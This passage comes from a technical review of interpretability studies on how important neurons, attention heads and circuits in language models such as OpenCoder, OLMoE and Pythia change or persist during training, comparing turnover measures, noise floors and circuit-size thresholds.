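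That refutes the prediction for OpenCoder's carriers. It is weaker evidence against the theory, because a language model in pretraining does not meet the theory's assumptions. Wilam also had to estimate each construct's frequency from a public collection of Python files instead of the model's own training data.

Another possible explanation is displacement, in which things the model learns later may take over neurons and push out the existing carriers. The share of neurons in no carrier set fell from 23% to 11% during the record, so unused neurons became scarcer. A construct's turnover was also slightly higher when the other constructs' sets grew more, but the correlation was only 0.09. Two findings count against displacement. Turnover did not follow how fast a layer filled up, and neurons that belonged to many sets changed least, although competition for them should be strongest.

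This is a weak test of interference from other learning, though. The prompts cover only Python, while OpenCoder learned 607 programming languages as well as English and Chinese. The prompts therefore leave out most of the material that could have displaced the carriers.

A third account, taken from research on vision models, is branching, in which a neuron's meaning widens to include related constructs while its response to the original one weakens. The data show no evidence of this once pairs of constructs with overlapping prompts are excluded. With those pairs included, when a neuron left a set, its response to constructs that shared a word with the old one rose 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as expected by chance. Wilam traced this to the prompts. Many prompts for the "for" loop contain "range", while the comparison prompts do not, so neurons that respond to "range" could count as carriers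 of "for". Without such pairs, the ratio was between 0.65 and 0.86.

Wilam considers equivalent implementations the best-supported explanation. On this account, many sets of neurons can do the same job, and training moves the network among them. This fits the findings that the loss is flat, neurons return, old sets lose their importance and the walk is confined. The explanation is incomplete because a flat valley alone does not make the weights move, so Wilam combines it with gradient noise and treats the two as descriptions of the same process at different levels.

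Weight decay is a possible explanation but has little support. The release does not specify how strong the decay was. At the training software's default setting, it would account for only a small part of each step, and the weights grew instead of shrinking.

Implicit regularisation, the movement towards flatter regions of the loss, is not among the five, though it would fit some of the findings. The raw response shrank for most constructs, but for 90 of them it stopped shrinking at some point, mostly between 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Under implicit regularisation, one would expect a change in one direction that later levels off, but other causes could also produce this pattern. Nobody has measured the flatness of the loss at these checkpoints, and doing so would be the obvious next step.

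Different tokens with the same grammatical role also steadily came to share more carrier neurons. For example, the word "for" is a different token at the start of an unindented line than after an indent, and at first the model represented the two quite differently. The overlap between their carrier sets was 44% of the maximum possible given the noise at the first checkpoint and 59% at the last. The overlap grew for all twelve constructs with such pairs of tokens, so the changes in membership were not entirely random.

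In the final phase of training, the learning rate fell from 0.0003 to 0.00001, and the carriers of all 169 constructs changed more slowly. The developers also changed the data in this phase. According to *OpenCoder*, 84% of the 100 billion tokens came from the original mix, about 12% were algorithmic code and the rest was synthetic. The slowdown could come from either change, so it does not show whether the learning rate controls the speed of drift. The loss in 7 of 23 series also fell below its earlier minimum, so the model may have stopped improving at these positions partly because the learning rate was too high.

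Wilam proposes training one model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. So far, the evidence comes from a single training run of one model, with one learning-rate schedule. The prompts are synthetic. The record begins at 4.19 billion tokens, when the carrier sets were already well defined, so it cannot show how they formed. For a second model, Pythia-1.4B, Wilam has so far reported only how many of the constructs the prompts can test with that model's tokenizer.

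### Facts in a dense and a sparse model

OpenCoder is a dense model, which uses all its neurons for every token. Many current models are instead mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many separate blocks of neurons, the experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two open models, the dense OLMo-7B and the mixture-of-experts OLMoE-1B-7B. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer and uses eight for each token.

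They tested 906 pairs, such as a country and its capital or a word and its opposite. They measured a neuron's importance by how much adding its output to the residual stream increased the log-probability of the correct answer. They then compared the top 1% of neurons at each checkpoint with the top 1% at the next. They report Jaccard indices, which the table converts to the share of neurons that two sets of equal size have in common. The row for OpenCoder uses Wilam's figures for late pretraining.

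| Model | Neurons compared | Steps between checkpoints | Share in common | Share when measured twice at one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCoder-1.5B (dense) | Top 5% by response to a construct | 20,000 to 30,000 | 54% | 84% |
| OLMo-7B (dense) | Top 1% by effect on a fact | Neighbouring checkpoints, steps 100,000 to 600,000 | about 11% | not measured |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (sparse) | Top 1% by effect on a fact | Neighbouring checkpoints, steps 100,000 to 600,000 | about 40% | not measured |

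Two random sets would share 5% in the first row and 1% in the others. The important neurons were much more persistent in the sparse model than in the dense one, and the difference grew with time. OLMo's Jaccard index peaked at 10.2% around step 70,000 and fell to 4.9% by step 600,000, while OLMoE's reached 44.2% by step 1.2 million. In the attention layers, the indices were higher for both models but still far apart, ending at 15.1% for OLMo and 57.7% for OLMoE.

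Wang and colleagues describe OLMoE's path as exploration, refinement and consolidation, because its index rose to 27% at step 70,000, dipped to 17.1% at step 200,000 and then climbed. A simpler explanation for the dip may be that the gaps between checkpoints widen after step 100,000, which by itself lowers the overlap. The wider gaps could also account for some of OLMo's decline, but they cannot explain the difference between the models, whose averages cover the same range of steps.

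Wang and colleagues also masked the most important 1% of neurons in the MLP blocks, which lowered performance on the facts by 96% in OLMo and 35% in OLMoE. Masking the ten most important attention heads lowered it by 50% and 9%, respectively. They conclude that constant change makes the dense model, OLMo, fragile. The model with more turnover was also more fragile, but they tested only one model of each kind, so they cannot show that turnover causes fragility.

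### Reorganisation inside the experts

OLMoE may be stable because its router settles early. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that after 1% of pretraining, up to about 60% of the router's expert choices already matched those at the end, compared with 12.5% for random routing. After 40% of pretraining, up to about 80% matched. *FLAME-MoE* (2025), a study of another open family of sparse models, likewise found that most layers had reached over 70% agreement with their final routing by the midpoint of training.

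The neurons inside experts can change even when routing is stable. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, followed neurons through 34 pretraining checkpoints of OLMoE and seven of OpenMoE, an older sparse model. They used fixed samples of text from eleven domains, including code, mathematics, medicine and law. They measured a neuron's importance by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, scaled by the router's weight on its expert, and summed these values over an expert's neurons to get the expert's importance.

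| Rank correlation between checkpoints | OLMoE | OpenMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, neighbouring checkpoints | 0.990 | 0.916 |
| Neurons, neighbouring checkpoints | 0.939 | 0.842 |
| Experts, first and last checkpoints | 0.433 | 0.526 |
| Neurons, first and last checkpoints | 0.337 | 0.450 |

The ranking of experts looks almost fixed between neighbouring checkpoints, while the neurons keep changing. Both change a great deal over all of pretraining.

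To separate changes inside experts from changes in routing, Zhou and colleagues looked for cases where at most 5% of tokens would have had to move between experts to match the later distribution, but the neuron ranking still changed noticeably (a correlation below 0.90). They found 240 cases in OLMoE and 27 in OpenMoE, each for one domain and one layer. On fresh text, 209 of the OLMoE cases and 22 of the OpenMoE cases met both conditions again. In all 267 original cases, importance shifted more within experts than between them.

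Random variation in the text samples could produce some changes of this size. In the OLMoE cases, rankings from two different samples at the same checkpoint had a median correlation of only about 0.84. But the changes also correlated across samples (0.58), so they were not just noise. The correlation of 0.337 between the first and last checkpoints is also far lower than sampling error seems likely to cause.

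The degree of specialisation stayed nearly constant. After 20 billion tokens, the top neurons from two samples of the same domain overlapped by about 71% in OLMoE, compared with 21% for samples from different domains. This gap of about 50 percentage points changed by less than two points during the rest of pretraining. OLMoE had neurons specialised for code both early in pretraining and at the end, but they were largely different neurons.

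Neuron rankings changed much less after pretraining. In OLMoE, the correlation between the rankings before and after supervised fine-tuning was 0.97, and later stages left the ranking almost unchanged. The ranking in another model, Instella, changed more during supervised fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.85. This change was larger than the typical change between neighbouring OLMoE pretraining checkpoints, so a base model's list of important neurons should be rechecked before it is applied to the fine-tuned version.

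### Does a sparse architecture make neurons more stable?

Zhou and colleagues' findings do not directly contradict those of Wang and colleagues, though both studied OLMoE. Zhou and colleagues ranked all the neurons, while Wang and colleagues looked only at the top 1%. Zhou and colleagues' longest comparison also starts at step 5,000, before much of the learning had happened.

But the results make it hard to describe OLMoE as locked in. Wang and colleagues' evidence for early locking is strongest for whole layers, whose relative importance correlated at 0.97 across checkpoints in OLMoE, compared with 0.54 in OLMo. The importance of each of OLMoE's 16 layers can stay the same while the importance of individual neurons within it changes. Only about 13% of the top 1% of neurons at step 100,000 were still in the top 1% at step 300,000. The network appears more stable when measured in larger units,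 so a claim about its stability has to specify the unit.

Early routing could still explain part of the difference from the dense model. A token reaches only an eighth of OLMoE's neurons in each layer, so the top 1% of all neurons makes up 8% of those available for that token. If the routing were completely fixed and the important neurons were drawn at random from the available ones, two sets would share 8% of their members, giving a Jaccard index of 4.2%, compared with about 0.5% without fixed routing. OLMoE's measured average was 25%, so by this rough calculation for a single token, fixed routing alone explains only a small part of the overlap. The rest has to come from persistence within experts, or from a few neurons that dominate whatever the input.

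The comparison between OLMo and OLMoE cannot isolate the effect of architecture because the models differ in depth (32 layers versus 16), weights used per token (about 7 billion versus 1.3 billion) and training data. OLMoE's data contained more code and mathematics, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Each model was also trained only once.

The missing noise floor is at least as serious a problem. Wang and colleagues showed that their sets overlap more than random ones, but they did not measure the same checkpoint twice with fresh facts. If importance scores are noisier in the dense model, its sets would overlap less even with identical weights. OLMo's overlap of 11% could therefore reflect rapid drift, poor repeatability or both. For the same reason, it does not show that OLMo drifts faster than OpenCoder, whose neurons Wilam selected by their response to a construct rather than their effect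 on an answer.

A fair test would be to train dense and sparse models on the same data with the same learning-rate schedule, using several seeds for each. Neurons would be scored at every checkpoint with two independent sets of prompts, and comparisons would be made between checkpoints that are equally far apart. Repeating the sparse runs with a router frozen early in training would show how much of any extra stability comes from the routing.

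## Attention heads and circuits that differ at equal accuracy

Pythia-160m has 144 attention heads, whereas OpenCoder-1.5B has 147,456 neurons. With so few heads, researchers can intervene on every head and every pair of heads instead of relying on a ranked list. They can also count how many heads a behaviour depends on and compare that count across training runs. Matching heads by number wouldn't work, because heads in the same layer can swap places without changing the network's function. Head 7 in one run therefore has no particular relation to head 7 of the same layer in another.

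### Separate runs with similar accuracy

*The price of knowing how a network computes*, which also develops statistical guarantees for claims about circuits, defines circuit size through interchange interventions. A set of components succeeds on a pair of inputs if giving them their activations from the second input makes the network prefer the second input's answer. Then

circuit size = number of components in the smallest set that succeeds on more than a share τ of the pairs

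where τ is usually 90%.

The simplest test used 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units each. The networks read six binary digits one at a time and kept track of whether the number of ones so far was odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. After the third digit, the researchers replaced the values of some hidden units with those the network would have had after a different set of three digits, then checked whether the later output changed accordingly. Replacing two units' values was enough in ten networks, while nineteen needed three and one needed four. The researchers calculated the success rates of all 64 subsets of units over all 512 combinations of inputs, so neither sampling error nor an incomplete search can explain the differences.

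For language models, the main task was indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence about two people with the name that occurs only once. If John gives a drink, the answer is "Mary", and in the partner prompt, where Mary gives it, the answer is "John". The researchers swapped the outputs of heads at the last position of the prompt, using 1,000 such pairs. They did this for the ten runs of Pythia-160m, which ended training with accuracies between 91% and 99%.

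| Smallest set of heads that carries the answer | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| One head | 2 |
| Two heads | 4 |
| Three heads | 3 |
| Five heads (a set of three or four may exist) | 1 |

The best single head succeeded on 99.4% of the pairs in one run and on only 23.6% in another. Accuracy is a poor indicator of this difference. One of the runs that need a single head is 99% accurate, and the run that needs about five is 97% accurate.

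The size of a circuit also depends on the task. For subject-verb agreement and for choosing between "he" and "she", the search found sufficient sets of two to four heads. For induction, which here means continuing a pair of random words that has already occurred twice, it found none with fewer than twelve. Larger models don't necessarily need more heads. Three Qwen2.5 models recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion needed three.

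Separate training runs can produce circuits of the same size. Researchers at Stanford had trained five models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, using the same recipe but different seeds. In each model, exactly one pair of heads passed the 90% threshold for indirect objects, and no single head did. OpenAI's original GPT-2 small needed three heads, but it was trained with a different recipe, so the difference may not be due to chance.

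These counts cover only heads that act at the last position, so two runs with the same count could still differ in how earlier heads and neurons prepare the information.

### Comparing what heads attend to

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared attention heads across training runs without using a task. They trained small GPT-like models in 26 configurations with 2 to 12 layers, using 50 seeds per configuration except for the two 12-layer configurations, which had five each. They compared heads using their attention patterns, meaning how strongly a head draws on each earlier token at every position of a prompt.

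stability of a head = average, over the other runs, of its highest cosine similarity with any head in the same layer

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth and then rose again. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was roughly 40% to 80% of the way through the network. Matching each head to heads in any layer raised the scores slightly but did not change the overall trend.

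The dip in the middle layers may partly come from how stability is measured. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours, while middle-layer heads are the most distinct. If all the heads in a layer are alike, any one of them will have a good match in another run. Attention weights are also never negative, so the cosine similarity between two unrelated patterns is normally above zero. The first token of a prompt can attend only to itself, which gives all heads one entry in common. This entry counts for more in short prompts, which could partly explain why stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens.

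The 26 configurations consist of 13 architectures, each trained both with Adam, without weight decay, and with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, at a strength of 0.1. Heads were more stable with weight decay in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLP blocks, although the models predicted text about equally well with either optimiser. The gain in stability was small in 2- and 4-layer models with MLP blocks. The 8-layer models are better evidence for an effect of weight decay than the 12-layer models because they used the same learning rate with both optimisers, whereas the 12-layer models used 0.0001 with AdamW and 0.00005 with Adam.

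The higher scores may not mean that the heads' functions became more similar. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine which tokens a head attends to, tended to be less stable, and larger weights usually make attention more concentrated. Two heads that focus sharply on different tokens have a cosine similarity near zero, but two heads that spread their attention widely have a high similarity even if their functions differ. Weight decay could therefore raise the score by making attention more diffuse. Interchange interventions on both sets of models would show whether the heads' causal roles also became more alike.

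An attention pattern shows where a head reads from, but not what it writes or whether later layers use that output. Bali and colleagues also ablated the heads of one run per configuration. In later layers, less stable heads tended to matter more to the model's predictions than stable heads in the same layer, but the correlations were small and noisy. They also found that the residual stream was more similar across runs than the heads that write to it. However, they measured the residual stream's similarity differently, using centred kernel alignment, so the two sets of scores are only loosely comparable.

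### Several sufficient sets in the same weights

Circuits can also differ because one network contains several sets of components that are each enough to produce the same behavior. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested this in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using two-step questions such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. In each test, he replaced the subset's activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step (France in this example).

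Changing all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate step to the correct answer in 28 of 32 cases. Changing 12 random neurons never did. In 17 of the 28 cases, two non-overlapping subsets of the 12 neurons were each enough to change the model's preference. This was more common when the model had been less confident in its answer (13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results. Substituting activations from unrelated questions also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect is general disruption.

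If several sets of heads are each sufficient, a search may return one set at one checkpoint and another at the next, even though both sets work at both checkpoints. A researcher who compared only the two lists would report a turnover of 100%. Testing the old set on the new weights avoids this mistake. Alternatives do not always exist. Each of the Stanford models, for example, has only one sufficient pair of heads.

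### Change within one run, and the effect of a threshold

Tigges and colleagues had already reported in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that circuit size can fluctuate considerably during training even when the algorithm stays the same. *The price of knowing how a network computes* examined 29 checkpoints from the original Pythia-160m run and three from each of the other nine runs, on four tasks. In 161 cases, accuracy differed by less than two percentage points between successive checkpoints. In 106 of those cases, the size of the smallest sufficient set found changed at a threshold of 80%, 90% or 95%.

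This count overstates how much the networks changed. Circuit size is a whole number that depends on a cut-off, so a small change in a success rate can change it by one or more. For example, the table shows the success rate of the best pair of heads, from a pool of 14 candidates, in one of the Stanford models during the second half of training. The model's accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%.

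| Training step | Success rate of the best pair | Circuit size at a 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 95.8% | 2 |
| 250,000 | 93.7% | 3 |
| 300,000 | 94.4% | 3 |
| 350,000 | 94.0% | 3 |
| 400,000 | 96.3% | 2 |

The circuit seems to gain a head and then lose it, but the success rate never changed by more than 2.6 points. With a 90% threshold, two heads would have been enough throughout.

The choice of prompts and the search method add to the problem. With 1,000 pairs of prompts, a success rate near 90% has a standard error of about one point, so fresh prompts could reverse a narrow crossing. The search for larger sets considered only the 24 most influential heads and may have missed a smaller set. In 33 of the 106 cases, a single head was enough at one checkpoint and no single head was at the other. These cases do not depend on the search, because the researchers tested all 144 heads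 individually, but they could still be narrow crossings, such as a fall from 91% to 89%.

A large fall in a success rate is much harder to dismiss. In the run with the most checkpoints, accuracy on indirect objects stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end, while the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. Since no head had a rate above 29% at the end, the head that had reached 93% must have fallen by at least 64 points. Neither sampling error nor the placement of a threshold can produce a fall that large, or the difference between 99.4% and 23.6% across the ten final models.

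The head's contribution may have changed less than these percentages suggest, because each pair of prompts counts only as a success or a failure. If the model's preferences on the two prompts are equally strong, a swap succeeds when the head's sufficiency is above 50%. If sufficiency varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points, a fall in its average from 65% to 44% would lower the success rate from 93% to about 29%. The head's own output could also have stayed the same if other heads had started to supply the same information.

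### The handover in subject-verb agreement

Yao and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by using graded measures of necessity and sufficiency. They studied sentences with a phrase between the subject and the verb, such as those beginning "The key to the cabinet", in Pythia-1B and ten seeds of Pythia-410m. They used 400 sentence pairs to find components and another 192 to test them. A pair counted as correct only if the model got both sentences right.

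At step 512, the models still preferred singular verbs regardless of the subject, and none reached 2% accuracy. By step 2,000, the ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9%. By the end of training, the median had fallen to 91.7%, and Pythia-1B had lost about four points. Pythia-1B's remaining errors were on sentences in which another noun differs in number from the subject, such as "The key to the cabinets". Its average preference for the correct verb still grew slightly, from 3.21 to 3.48 in log-probability, but it did worse on these sentences, so its final performance was only roughly equal to its performance at step 2,000.

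The next table shows how control passed from one head to another in Pythia-1B. Each value is the lower of the head's necessity and sufficiency scores.

| Training step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | at most 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
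| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The handover was gradual, and for some time all three heads carried a substantial part of the information. Most of the handover happened before step 50,000, but the head in layer 13 was still gaining influence after that. The two heads it replaced, both in layer 15, take the subject's number almost entirely from the subject itself, but by the end of training the head in layer 13 was also taking it from the preposition ("to" in the example), about half as much as from the subject.

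In the ten seeds of Pythia-410m, the leading head at step 2,000 was also the leading head at the end of training in four runs, but not in the other six. Two of those six had sudden jumps in the loss, so the leading head changed in four of the eight normal runs. In one of them, it changed from a head in layer 22 with a score of 85.0% to a head in layer 16 with 48.6%. Yao and colleagues also report that the top three heads changed in every run. That is weaker evidence, because a head can rank third with a very low score. In Pythia-1B, the third-place head scored only 7.2% at step 2,000 and 6.4% at the end.

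### Neurons that stay while the heads change

Yao and colleagues also looked for the neurons that process the subject's number at the subject's position. In Pythia-1B, the smallest group of these neurons that reached 50% necessity and sufficiency shrank quickly after the model learned agreement.

| Training step | Neurons in the set | Shared with the set in the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | – |
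| 5,000 | 83 | 70 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 40 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 21 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 20 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 29 |

Turnover is misleading when a set shrinks this much. Only 70 of the 555 neurons at step 2,000 were in the next set, a turnover of 87%, but that set had only 83 neurons, so the overlap could not have been much larger. Yao and colleagues therefore divide the overlap by the size of the smaller set, which gives 84%. Of the 21 neurons at step 18,000, 18 were still in the set at the end of training. Measurement errors tend to reduce overlap, so the high overlap after step 5,000 is good evidence of persistence even without a noise floor.

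The exact sizes are less reliable. Yao and colleagues tested groups whose sizes were powers of two and estimated the values in between, and the result depends on the 50% threshold. With a threshold of 70%, Pythia-1B's set grew again by the end of training. The fall from 555 neurons to a few dozen is too large for these uncertainties to matter much. The sets also shrank in the eight normal seeds of Pythia-410m, from between 345 and 766 neurons at step 2,000 to between 6 and 58.

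The two runs with jumps in the loss behaved differently. In one, the set had 12 neurons at step 50,000 and 30 at the end, with none in common. The earlier list of neurons was therefore completely out of date, even though the model had no lasting change in its ability to do agreement. In the other, 34 of the 35 neurons at step 50,000 were missing from the final set of 255. That model had lost much of its ability and had to relearn it, so its change of neurons does not count as drift. The sets grew at the same time as the loss jumped, so a jump is a good reason to recheck old findings.

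Yao and colleagues tested how neurons and heads were connected by measuring the effect of changing a neuron, then measuring it again while keeping the information one head took from the neuron's position unchanged. The part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. For neurons that come after the heads, they instead changed the head's output and restored the neuron. Early in training, most of the important neurons worked with head 7 of layer 15. Later, many worked with both this head and the layer 13 head, and by the end most worked mainly with the layer 13 head.

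This rerouting is possible because any later head can read what a neuron adds to the residual stream, so a new head can take over moving information from the same neurons. In Pythia-1B, a claim from step 18,000 about which neurons represent a plural subject would have remained mostly true, but a claim from step 8,000 about which head matters most would not.

These neurons persisted, whereas Wilam found steady turnover among the carriers of Python constructs in OpenCoder-1.5B. Wilam studied much larger sets, chosen by their response rather than by their effect on the output. The neurons with the strongest effect on a behaviour may be unusually stable, but the two studies differ in too many ways to test this.

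### The final agreement circuit

For the last checkpoint of Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues built a circuit from only 18 neurons and the head in layer 13. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and respond strongly to plural nouns, but hardly to singular nouns or other words. The other eight act just before the verb, where three favour the correct verb form and five work against it.

The circuit had a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. Including all the neurons in the layers and positions studied, about 6,000 times as many as in the circuit, with the same head raised these figures to 83% and 88%. A single direction in the head's output had about the same effect as the whole output. The circuit also worked on sentences with relative clauses and sentences from Wikipedia, but adding an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", reduced its sufficiency to 42%.

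Building the circuit involved several manual judgements, and no comparable work was done on the early circuit. The large reduction in the number of important neurons is well supported, but nobody knows how small a circuit the same work would have produced at step 2,000.

The trend towards fewer neurons did not extend to the heads either. In eight of the ten seeds of Pythia-410m, the leading head at the end of training had a lower score than the leading head at step 2,000, but in Pythia-1B the leading head's score rose. A network can evidently concentrate a behaviour in fewer neurons at one stage of the computation while spreading it over more heads at another.

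### An early circuit that the final model hides

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied an earlier period of training, when performance is still changing. On indirect object identification, Pythia models pass through a stage in which they prefer the wrong name. At step 2,000, Pythia-160m chose the correct name, which is the one that occurs only once, in 31.7% of prompts, where chance is 50%. Its loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout this stage. Nine other training runs of the same model showed the same dip, with an average low point of 27.7%.

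Dahiya and Blondin traced the preference for the wrong name to a group of heads that copy the repeated name. They selected these heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another, replacing each head's output with its average over prompts in which no name was repeated. At the low point, this replacement moved the preference towards the correct name in Pythia-160m, 410M and 1B, and in a separately trained 160M model. They then changed only the information that these heads read from the first mention of the repeated name. The heads' contribution shifted towards the substituted name, which shows that the heads were copying a particular name and not just favouring repeated ones.

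In the finished Pythia-160m, a head in layer 8 does much to suppress the repeated name. At the low point, it directed less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of that name. This rose to 85% a thousand steps later and 93% by the end of training. Replacing this head's output in the finished model lowered the preference for the correct name from 3.79 to about 1.13 in log-probability, but accuracy was still 78%, so other heads contribute too.

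In the most informative experiment, Dahiya and Blondin copied the suppressing head's weights from the final checkpoint into the same head at the low point, leaving the rest of the early model unchanged.

| Model | Accuracy with the final head in the early model | Share of the difference in preference recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 68.7% | 35.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 89.3% | 67.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 81.0% | 40.5% |

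The early models evidently already contained much of the information the final head needs, in a form it could use. The rescue was incomplete, so changes elsewhere in the network must also have contributed to the recovery.

The causal role of the second mention of the repeated name reversed during training. In Pythia-160m, replacing the residual stream at this position with random values improved the model's preference by 0.92 at the low point but worsened it by 4.13 at the end. Dahiya and Blondin found related reversals in larger Pythia models, two GPT-2 models and OLMo-1B, and on the Greater-Than task, but did not establish that the same circuit was responsible.

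This change is learning rather than drift, because the model got much better at the task. It still matters to anyone explaining a behaviour from the finished weights, which give little sign that copying once dominated. Intervening on the second mention at step 2,000 would also have led a researcher to the opposite conclusion about its effect from intervening at the end of training.

### What remains unexplained

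None of these studies establishes why the heads change. Yao and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the early agreement circuit forms partly by chance from features that happen to be useful, and then serves as a scaffold for a sparser and more specialised one. The shrinking sets of neurons, which levelled off around the middle of training, look like the implicit regularisation that Ratzon and colleagues found in small networks. The changes among heads fit that pattern less well. Agreement in Pythia-1B moved from two heads to mainly one, while indirect object identification in a run of Pythia-160m moved from one head to about five. New leading heads appeared in earlier layers in three seeds of Pythia-410m, in later layers in two, and in the same layer in one.

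Interference from other learning could produce these mixed results, because each head also contributes to other tasks. Testing this would require measuring whether a new head takes over when the model improves at another task that uses the old head, which researchers have not done. Weight decay is the only training choice whose effect any of these studies examined. Bali and colleagues compared finished models, not checkpoints from one run, so their results do not show whether weight decay slows the turnover of heads during training.

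The cause of the early copying stage is also unknown. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppressing a name may become useful only once the model has begun to copy it, or that the training data may favour learning to copy first. Changing the data would help to decide between these explanations, as would blocking the copying heads during training and observing whether suppression still develops.

A similar experiment could test the scaffold hypothesis for agreement. Researchers could resume training several copies of Pythia-1B from step 5,000, when the head in layer 13 scored only 11.5%, and give each copy the data in a different order. If the same head took over every time, something already present at that step must favour it. If different heads took over, chance would have a larger role. Disabling the layer 15 heads in some copies would show whether the new circuit needs the old one to form.

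## What stays the same: algorithms, features and readable information

When one head replaces another, the network may still solve the task in the same way, in which case a description of the method stays true although the list of heads goes out of date. Tigges and colleagues argued for this in 2024, before most of the evidence of turnover existed. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, following four tasks through 300 billion tokens of training: indirect object identification, Greater-Than, subject-verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she".

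### An algorithm with changing parts

Earlier research identified several kinds of attention head by what they do. A name-mover head attends to a name in the prompt and copies it to the output. A successor head raises the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". In Pythia-160m, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, in layer 5, lost its function towards the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 gained it. The model's performance stayed roughly level.

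To find out whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished Pythia-160m identifies indirect objects. They found three steps:

1. Induction heads, which look for earlier occurrences of the current word, register that a name has been repeated. In larger models, duplicate-token heads also do this.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name movers away from the repeated name.
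3. Name movers copy the other name to the output, and copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated one.

They then measured each step at other checkpoints with path patching, which changes a component's output but lets the change reach the answer only through chosen later components:

share explained = effect of ablating the named heads / effect of ablating all heads that could feed the same step

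If ablating every head that feeds the name movers lowers the preference for the right name by 2.0, and ablating only the S-inhibition heads lowers it by 1.2, the S-inhibition heads explain 60% of that step. In the models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these shares stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. "The same algorithm" meant that the same kinds of head kept explaining most of each step, even if the individual heads of each kind changed.

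This test could have detected a change in the algorithm, because the shares would have fallen if other kinds of head had taken over. But it covered only one of the four tasks, with 70 prompts, and a share just above 50% leaves almost half the effect unexplained. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. The components of the circuits changed more than the algorithm did, especially in the smaller models, and the pronoun circuit changed significantly even late in training.

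### Circuits that settle early

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, report that even which components belong to a circuit settles early for some circuits. They traced circuits for eight semantic roles through the training of Pythia-1B. A semantic role is the part something plays in an event, such as its destination or instrument. A model should predict a destination like "office" after "The courier delivered the package to the", and an instrument like "truck" after "The courier delivered the package with the".

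Aljaafari and colleagues considered a circuit consolidated once its 20 most important nodes had a Jaccard index of at least 0.6 with those at the next checkpoint (at least 15 shared nodes), for at least two checkpoints in a row. The circuits for seven of the eight roles met this criterion by step 5,000, and the circuit for the beneficiary role met it at step 50,000. They report that late refinement changed the strength of connections but not the basic structure.

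The criterion is weaker than it looks, because a node can be either an attention head or a whole MLP block with thousands of neurons. The final circuits have 18 to 22 nodes, and only two to seven of these are heads. Pythia-1B has 16 MLP blocks, so nearly all of them must be in every circuit. Two 20-node circuits with the same 16 blocks but no heads in common would have a Jaccard index of 16/24, or 0.67, and would meet the criterion.

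The circuit for expressions of time met the criterion at step 5,000, but the diagram of its strongest connections has no attention heads at step 71,000 and seven at the end of training. Some of these heads may have been present earlier with weaker connections. For some roles, the share of the model's performance that the circuit could reproduce on its own also rose and fell sharply, while the circuit's structure changed smoothly. The results are good evidence that the model keeps using the same MLP blocks, but they provide little information about the neurons inside them.

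### Neurons that appear in every training run

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. It found that 1% to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as counterparts in the other models. Most of these neurons had a clear interpretation.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, asked whether such neurons last. They compared five Stanford versions of GPT-2 small at steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000, using 5 million tokens of text. For each neuron, they took its highest correlation with any neuron in another model and subtracted the highest correlation after randomly mixing the other model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5.

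The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% to 5.7% over this period. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. If the universal neurons at each checkpoint were a random selection, only about 6% would still be universal at the next. This is the best evidence that some individual neurons last through long stretches of training.

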